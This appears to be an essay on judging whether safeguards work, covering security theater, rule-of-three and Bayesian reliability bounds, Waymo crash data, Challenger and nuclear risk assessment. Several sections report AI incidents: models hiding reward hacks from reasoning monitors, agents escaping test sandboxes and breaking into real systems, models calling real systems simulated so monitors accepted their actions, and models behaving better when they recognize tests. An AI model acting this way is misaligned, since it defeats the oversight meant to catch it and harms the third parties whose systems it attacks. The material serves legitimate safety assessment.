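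Airport workers can enter secure areas with a badge instead of going through passenger screening. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found lapses at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. Better passenger scanners would not fix these lapses.

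### Costs, and the case for security theater

A safeguard that works can still do harm elsewhere. Garrick Blalock and colleagues at Cornell University estimated in 2007 that new baggage screening had reduced air travel by about 6% in late 2002, and that the switch to driving led to more than 100 extra road deaths. The estimate depends on a guess about how many people would otherwise have flown, but an assessor who counts only events on airplanes would miss those deaths.

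A safeguard's effect on people's feelings also matters, and *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends security theater on that basis. A hospital Schneier visited put radio tags on newborns' ankles, and an alarm sounded if a tagged baby passed through the ward door. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thinks the tags were mainly meant to calm mothers when doctors took their babies away for tests. If people are more frightened than the danger warrants, a cheap measure that calms them brings their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier makes the same argument about tamper-resistant medicine packaging and about the National Guard troops who stood in airports after September 11 with unloaded guns.

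The tags may not be security theater. If they cost $10 a baby and stopped every abduction, hospitals would spend about $3.75 million per abduction prevented, which some people would consider worthwhile. Schneier says abductions had since become much rarer, which makes each one more expensive to prevent, but he doesn't give the current rate or the price of a tag.

Schneier's argument also needs evidence that the tags calm people. They could instead make a mother think about abduction for the first time. A hospital could find out by asking mothers on wards with and without the tags how worried they are. It could also tell mothers the odds of abduction instead of using tags, but people tend to give too much weight to rare dangers they read about, so Schneier may be right that a tag works better.

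This kind of reassurance stays the same when the danger grows. The soldiers would have been just as comforting during a week when an attack was likely. Their effect also depends on travelers not knowing that the guns had no bullets, and travelers who find out may stop trusting safeguards that do work. At a Baghdad checkpoint, where people had good reason to be afraid, a device that reassured them helped get them killed. Security theater is therefore defensible only when someone has measured the danger separately and keeps measuring it, and when the theater costs little and doesn't replace anything better. Schneier accepts most of this and considers security theater a bad trade most of the time.

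### AI safeguards that were not running

AI companies use classifiers, separate programs that read a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic uses them to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the scale at about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The middle term in the coverage calculation was therefore zero for that route, however good the classifiers were.

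The gap lasted because a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged. An empty log could mean either that nobody had asked anything dangerous or that nothing was being checked. Sending a harmless test message that the classifier should block on each platform would have revealed the problem on the first day.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 conversations it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the models' limits. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that nothing dramatic happened, though its strength depends on how many dangerous conversations the search would miss. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

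*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by a security practitioner, describes another incident, in which AI agents ran at Anthropic without monitoring. Staff discovered them by accident, and only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs. Outsiders can be better at finding such problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding ways around the company's safeguards.

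Companies also switch safeguards off on purpose. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warn that laboratories often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. The article gives no figure, but OpenAI has said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in a test during which its agents broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic has acknowledged something similar about its own tests. Disabling safeguards for a test is sensible because testers can't see what a model is capable of if it refuses dangerous requests. But the test's containment then has to provide all the protection, and people who know only the public product may assume that its safeguards apply inside the company too.

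### When the warning signs disappear

A safeguard can also run everywhere and still monitor the wrong thing. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from the company's production models, that penalized shortcuts when they appeared in the written reasoning.

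Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

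For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. The model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty itself probably caused the silence. The percentages come from one small run and may not carry over exactly to other models. The same problem came up in the phishing trial, where a click rate could fall without anyone becoming harder to fool. To detect it, an assessor needs a second measure that the safeguard doesn't act on, such as an inspection of the finished work.

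### The 2026 incidents: bad security or bad conduct?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how the test would grade them. Anthropic then found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

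In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that cybersecurity practitioners have mostly blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers have mostly blamed a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. These researchers expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and better at hiding their reasoning.

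Much of the evidence favors the practitioners. In Anthropic's three incidents, someone had mistakenly left the internet connected in a test environment run by an outside company, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company relied largely on a single layer of defense. Representative Greg Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that, by OpenAI's own account, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized communication between agents in late May, but nobody escalated it.

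An open connection doesn't explain why a model would attack a stranger's computer, though. The UK institute had deliberately given the models internet access. The security practitioner's review reports that testers ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs a model took action against real targets. In the other 112, the models had internet access but didn't attack.

Anthropic blames both its security and its models. It suspects the models of motivated reasoning because they kept treating the systems as simulated after seeing evidence that they were real. It also suspects them of pursuing a narrow goal recklessly. But it concedes that the testers had misled the models. The testers had told them there was no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website.

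To study this behavior, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. In the same simulations, the model from before that training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. The difference must therefore come from training, so developers can make such behavior better or worse. But the experiment doesn't establish that cheating in training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says it was probably at most part of the cause.

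Either repair would have been enough for most of these incidents. The models in Anthropic's three cases could not have reached anyone if the connection had been closed, and they would have done no damage through an open connection if they had stopped when they met a real system. Commentators disagree about what to work on next. Kapoor and Narayanan would prioritize control, meaning the barriers and monitoring around an agent, and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz objects to treating each escape as somebody's particular mistake. He would assume that an AI can escape, and he regards even the attempt as a critical failure.

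Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case for the near term, because engineers can test a barrier directly, while a model may recognize that its conduct is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This advantage could shrink, because stronger models will presumably find more flaws like the previously unknown one that let OpenAI's agents out of a sealed environment. Anthropic now wants its outside testers to let the model look for a way out before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and with the internet disconnected.

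## What a record without failures shows

A barrier that has held in every test may still fail at a rate that matters. For example, the billing agent's 10,000 tests without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of about 3 in 10,000. The calculation behind that figure works for any system, as long as the tests resemble real use and somebody would have noticed a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent has the same chance, p, of leaking a record in every reply, and one reply doesn't affect another. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 1,000, the agent would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so the company can safely rule that rate out. If p were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about 90%, so passing them all would not be surprising.

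If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability per trial, p, is the value at which that record would have a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If customers use the agent a million times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 leaks a day. This is an upper bound, and the agent may leak far less often or never, but the tests can't rule out 300 a day. The company would need about 300,000 tests without a leak to support the claim proposed earlier, that the agent leaks in at most one of every 100,000 replies, with 95% confidence.

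The calculation still works after a few failures, but the bound is higher. If λ = np is the expected number of failures in n tests, the chance of at most one failure is e^−λ × (1 + λ), which drops to 5% when λ is 4.74. The chance of at most two failures is e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2), which drops to 5% when λ is 6.30.

| Failures seen in n tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bound after 10,000 tests | Leaks a day at a million uses |
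|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.0 in 10,000 | up to 300 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.7 in 10,000 | up to 474 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.3 in 10,000 | up to 630 |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is good enough. If a company tests 1,000 agents that all have a leak rate of 3 in 10,000, about 50 of them will pass 10,000 tests without a leak, though they are as bad as the rest. To say how probable it is that a particular agent is good, an assessor also needs some idea of how common good agents are.

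### Failures too rare to test for

For some systems, one failure in a million uses would be intolerable. Regulators have long required that certain airliner equipment fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An airliner also has many critical systems, each with its own chance of failing.

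*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test for failure rates this low. Software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the required rate would take about 340 years of testing all 10,000 copies without a failure.

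Engineers have hoped to avoid this problem by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment. As testers removed six bugs from one program, its chance of failing on any input fell from 98% to 0.08%. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance per input of about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

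The wait grows because testing first finds the faults that cause errors most often and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one such fault barely lowers the failure rate, but a program can contain a great many of them.

The obstacle is smaller for software that people use rarely and testers can run quickly. In Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each needs only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. The obstacle is also fairly small for the billing agent because its makers can run 300,000 tests in parallel, although a person or a program then has to check every reply for leaks.

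Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should expect of a system that has run for some time without failure. If the observer initially considers every possible failure rate equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of the system surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of lasting another 1,000, but only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours without failure must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

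A developer's good reputation gives only limited assurance about its next product. If all eight of a company's earlier products met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives a 9 in 10 chance that the ninth will too. Littlewood and Strigini add that, for most methods of building software, there is little quantitative evidence that earlier products met such targets.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their basic message still valid. Fast, cheap computers had made it feasible to simulate far more operation. But the simulator or the program that checks whether each output is correct might be wrong, and simulating more hours does not reduce those doubts. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, which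 was 100 times as strict as the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

They also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed number such as 1 in 10,000. The lowest rate someone can demonstrate depends on the system and the testing budget. A reactor shutdown program of a few lines is a very different case from an air traffic control network.

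### Using what is known before the test

Engineers who put software in an airliner usually have reasons to trust it besides the test results, such as a simple design or a history of similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine these reasons with the results. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, which statisticians call a prior distribution. The test results then shift probability toward the failure rates that would have made those results likely.

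Hardly anyone has grounds for specifying a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing one for mathematical convenience adds unjustified assumptions. When tests produce few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 50% confident that this agent leaks at most once in a million replies." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim after the tests, and the assessor reports that confidence.

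When the record shows no failures, the worst prior puts the assessor's 50% on a rate of exactly one in a million, the highest that the statement allows. It puts the other 50% just above the limit in the claim, where a bad agent is hardest to tell from a good one. Suppose the claim is that the agent leaks at most once in 100,000 replies. The good agent would have a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and the bad agent about 90%. Confidence in the claim therefore rises from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%.

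So the 10,000 tests are almost no evidence for that claim, but they are good evidence that the agent leaks at most 3 times in 10,000. An agent that leaked more often than that would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, so confidence in this weaker claim rises to 95%.

Stronger evidence before testing begins greatly reduces the number of tests needed. To reach 95% confidence in the stricter claim, an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 327,000 failure-free tests, while one who starts at 90% needs about 83,000. This gives the company a reason to restrict what the agent can access and have outsiders check the restriction. The company also has a reason to exaggerate its starting confidence, so a reviewer should check that number carefully.

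*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extended the method to predictions, with a general formula for the lowest justified probability that software will handle its next m uses correctly, given any number of past successes and failures. In one example, the assessor wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 uses without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits to only a few coarse facts about that prior, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which facts.

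Under their formula, one failure can reduce the justified confidence to zero, however many successes surround it. This happens when the assessor has specified only how likely the failure probability is to be below a single cut-off. The worst-case prior then consists of a perfect program, which the failure has ruled out, and a very unreliable one. Salako and Muhammad defend this result, which looks absurd for software that nearly always works, as a sign that the assessor's stated beliefs were too limited to support any claim. The assessor can use it to identify what else to find out.

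### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

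The robotaxi company Waymo has since covered almost that distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly from carrying passengers. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks robot accidents for lawyers, lists a fatal collision involving a driverless Waymo in January 2025. A speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles, including the Waymo, which was empty.

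If that was the only fatal crash, the upper bound is 4.74 per 271.3 million miles, or about 1.75 per 100 million. The fleet would have to reach about 435 million miles, with no more fatal crashes, to bring the bound down to 1.09 per 100 million. Any further fatal crash would raise that mileage. An assessor who leaves out the crash because the Waymo was standing still must also leave out human drivers whom somebody else hit.

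The national death rate isn't a good benchmark for Waymo. It covers every kind of road, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas without much snow. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much from place to place. It also says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it doesn't report separately.

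Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the same mileage gives a much more precise estimate of their rate. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 180 where human drivers would have had about 1,020. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small is uncertain, but even its 95% upper confidence bound, 7.75, is 87% below the human figure.

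Chance therefore can't explain the difference, though a biased comparison could explain some of it. The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo also has to estimate how many injury crashes people never report to the police. But it makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes the human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo has published the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

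*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also reports that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles their cars drive, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for a company that volunteers its mileage.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data treat human drivers the same way. That rule is fair, but it could hide a driverless car's tendency to stop awkwardly and cause other people to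 collide.

In January 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that the question was still open. It remains open for deaths, but there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on injuries on surface streets in these cities. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but a rare software fault might kill people without first causing many lesser injuries. Waymo has also simulated its software in past fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people caused those crashes, the simulations can't reveal new kinds of crashes that software might cause.

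### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose the company tests its billing agent only on honest questions, but one real email in 1,000 comes from an attacker and half of the attacks succeed. The agent will then leak 500 records a day, above the calculated bound of 300. Testing it on more honest questions would lower the bound without reducing the leaks. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to compare the demands of two settings numerically, so a failure rate from one could not be converted into a rate for the other.

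An update also weakens the old evidence, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, which found that after a repair it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero, as testers are tempted to do. In the example with 46 future uses, the more cautious approach roughly doubles the total number of uses required, from 4,602 to 9,229.

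Waymo adds together the miles from all its software versions. This is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but a new version starts with no miles of its own, and the company relies on separate checks before releasing it. Zhao and colleagues propose that an assessor state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and count the old record as partial evidence for the new version.

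Tests that resemble one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If the 10,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 100 emails, and the agent handles all variations of an email alike, the company has in effect run only 100 tests. The bound is then 3%, or 30,000 leaks a day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that in some cases a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A long unbroken run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that each test merely repeated the last. A failure with successes on either side is evidence against repetition, and this can outweigh the evidence it gives that the software is unreliable.

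Unlike a bearing or an autopilot, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose the billing agent recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 1,000 tests are then evidence about real use, and the bound rises to 3,000 leaks a day.

A system can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, or they might wrongly state that those are simulated, as Claude Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about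 how far the result applies to real systems.

### Failures that nobody detected

A clean record is no evidence of safety if failures would have gone undetected. An assessor has to divide the bound by the share of failures that the detector catches. If the company's detector catches only half of the billing agent's leaks, the bound doubles to 600 a day. Few companies know what share of failures their detectors catch.

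On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three break-ins by the company's models. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. But the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set, so the company never scanned those. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

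Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

This is much better evidence than the first scan, but finding four known incidents is still a weak test. A search that misses half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.) Planting 300 invented incidents among the transcripts would be a far stronger test. If the search found them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for incidents of that kind would be about 1%.

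A detector can also make the same mistake as the system it monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

### How near misses come to look like safety

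A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but didn't. Anyone who counts only disasters will record it as a success.

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more damage after later flights. The design did not allow for this damage, but every shuttle returned safely until January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint on *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

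The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with losing one flight in eight, a much higher rate than NASA's managers believed. The damaged rings were evidence of real danger, but the managers found them reassuring. When a ring had eroded only a third of the way through, they spoke of a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its designers meant the beams not to crack at all.

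Looking only at the failures can mislead as well. The night before *Challenger* launched, engineers who worried about the cold looked at the earlier flights with damaged rings and found that damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission later added the flights without damage, it found that only 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had damage, compared with all 4 of the colder ones, and *Challenger* had launched at 36°F.

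In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the launch the normalization of deviance. Each time engineers found damage, they analyzed it, judged it acceptable and approved the next flight. When that flight returned safely, it seemed to confirm their judgment, and somewhat worse damage looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed NASA's rules. This is more worrying than if they had broken them, because honest and careful people could repeat the mistake. One protection is to write down before a flight how much damage would stop the next one.

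In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had students, NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck saved the mission. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily having lowered their estimate of the odds of failure. A lower estimate could have made the extra risk rational.

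In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became less cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and more cautious when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. In an incident report, the phrase "no customer data left the company" encourages the first reading and "the last remaining filter stopped it" encourages the second, though both may be true of the same event.

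Suppose a filter stopped 40 wrong attachments during the billing agent's 10,000 tests. The company could truthfully report no leaks, but the agent made the mistake 40 times, and the records stayed private only because the filter worked each time. A filter that misses 7% of wrong attachments could still stop 40 in a row. The company should count the 40 events as failures of the agent and as a rather small test of the filter.

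Investigators can sometimes replay a software near miss to see how much luck was involved, which the shuttle's engineers could not do. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model was attacking another organization's systems but stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points along the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original stop was weak evidence of good judgment.

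## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A town has to decide whether to accept a nuclear reactor before there have been enough meltdowns to show how often they happen. Engineers can estimate the rate by counting smaller failures, such as pumps that don't start, and calculating how often these would coincide and melt the core. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, can produce an estimate in months or years, whereas estimating the rate from a record of operation without failures might take centuries. However, the estimate may leave out an accident that nobody thought of.

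### Building the estimate

The billing agent is simple enough to illustrate the whole method. An assessor first lists initiating events, which are events that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe in a reactor. For the agent, suppose the event is a draft reply with another customer's record attached, and that this happens in 4 of every 1,000 replies. At a million replies a day, the agent writes 4,000 bad drafts daily. A full assessment would repeat the steps below for every other initiating event, such as an attack, and add up the results.

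Next, the assessor draws an event tree, which runs forward from the initiating event and splits in two wherever a safeguard can work or fail. Suppose a filter checks each draft, and the mail server then checks whether the record belongs to the recipient. A record leaks only if both miss the mistake.

A fault tree traces a safeguard's failure back to its causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, a filter fails if it is switched off, or if its keyword search and its AI reviewer both miss a record.

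The assessor then gives each cause a probability, based on logs, tests or expert judgment. Suppose the filter is off for 1 draft in 1,000, the keyword search misses 1 wrong record in 10, and the reviewer misses 1 in 20. Independent probabilities joined by "and" multiply, so the search and the reviewer both miss 1 record in 200. Small probabilities joined by "or" roughly add, so the filter fails on about 6 bad drafts in 1,000. If the mail server misses 1 in 100, the event tree gives these results:

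| What happens to a bad draft | Calculation | Drafts a day |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops it | 4,000 × 0.994 | 3,976 |
| The filter misses it and the mail server stops it | 4,000 × 0.006 × 0.99 | 23.76 |
| Both miss it and a record leaks | 4,000 × 0.006 × 0.01 | 0.24 |

The agent therefore leaks a record about once every four days. Five in six leaks happen because the keyword search, the reviewer and the mail server all miss the same record. Leaks in which the filter was off make up only 0.04 of the 0.24 leaks per day, so keeping the filter on all the time would prevent one leak in six.

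The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the result. Suppose the 90% range for each of those three miss rates runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. A computer picks a random value for each rate based on its range, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for this kind of leak runs from about one a month to more than one a day. But if one overconfident engineer supplied all three estimates, they may all be wrong in the same direction. The range could then run from one leak in four or five months to five a day.

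### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a reactor has two separate channels that can each shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the channels fail together once in a million demands.

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a flood or a mistake that a technician repeats on each. Both channels then fail together once in 20,000 demands (0.05 × 0.001), and independent failures that happen to coincide add only about one in a million. Each channel is as reliable as before, but the reactor is about 50 times as likely to fail to shut down as in the first calculation.

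Adding a third channel of the same kind would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too. Reducing the shared causes from 5% of failures to 1% would bring the figure to about one in 90,000. Engineers try to reduce shared causes by putting the channels in different rooms, buying them from different makers, or having them work on different principles.

In 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed knocked out the backup diesel generators for all three reactors that had been running, and all three cores melted. An assessor who multiplied the failure rates of the individual generators, as if they failed independently, would have estimated a tiny probability of losing them all.

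Versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if separate teams write them. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

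Testing may not reveal that failures are connected. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure. An AI model and its AI monitor can also fail together, as happened when Anthropic's new monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning.

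### Calculated and actual meltdowns

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the chance of a major accident in a modern reactor, which had thousands of safety components (Wellock, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, 2021). The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which included an appendix on failures with a common cause. The NRC describes the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

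Three years later, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed the study in their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*. The group's chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, summed up its view in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He had no reason to think that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that they had "greatly understated the uncertainty in their conclusions". Both can be true, because an estimate can be about right even when the range around it is much too narrow.

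In January 1979, the NRC's chairman responded to the review by sending Congress a policy statement, which said that the NRC no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Others thought the review was too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the 1975 results were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic.

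American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. That record is consistent with the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies about a 22% chance of at least one core melt in that time. But it doesn't confirm the estimate, because the 95% upper bound after one core melt is 4.74 in 5,000 reactor-years, or nearly 1 in 1,000.

Worldwide, the best-known accidents melted five cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, where the rate in Rasmussen's study would predict one. If meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about 1 in 270. But the three at Fukushima had a common cause. Counting them as one accident leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The study was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. The actual rate therefore looks several times higher than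 the study's estimate, but not hundreds of times higher.

Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study was better at ranking dangers than at estimating the total risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling.

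### The space shuttle

When Richard Feynman investigated the loss of *Challenger*, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers'.

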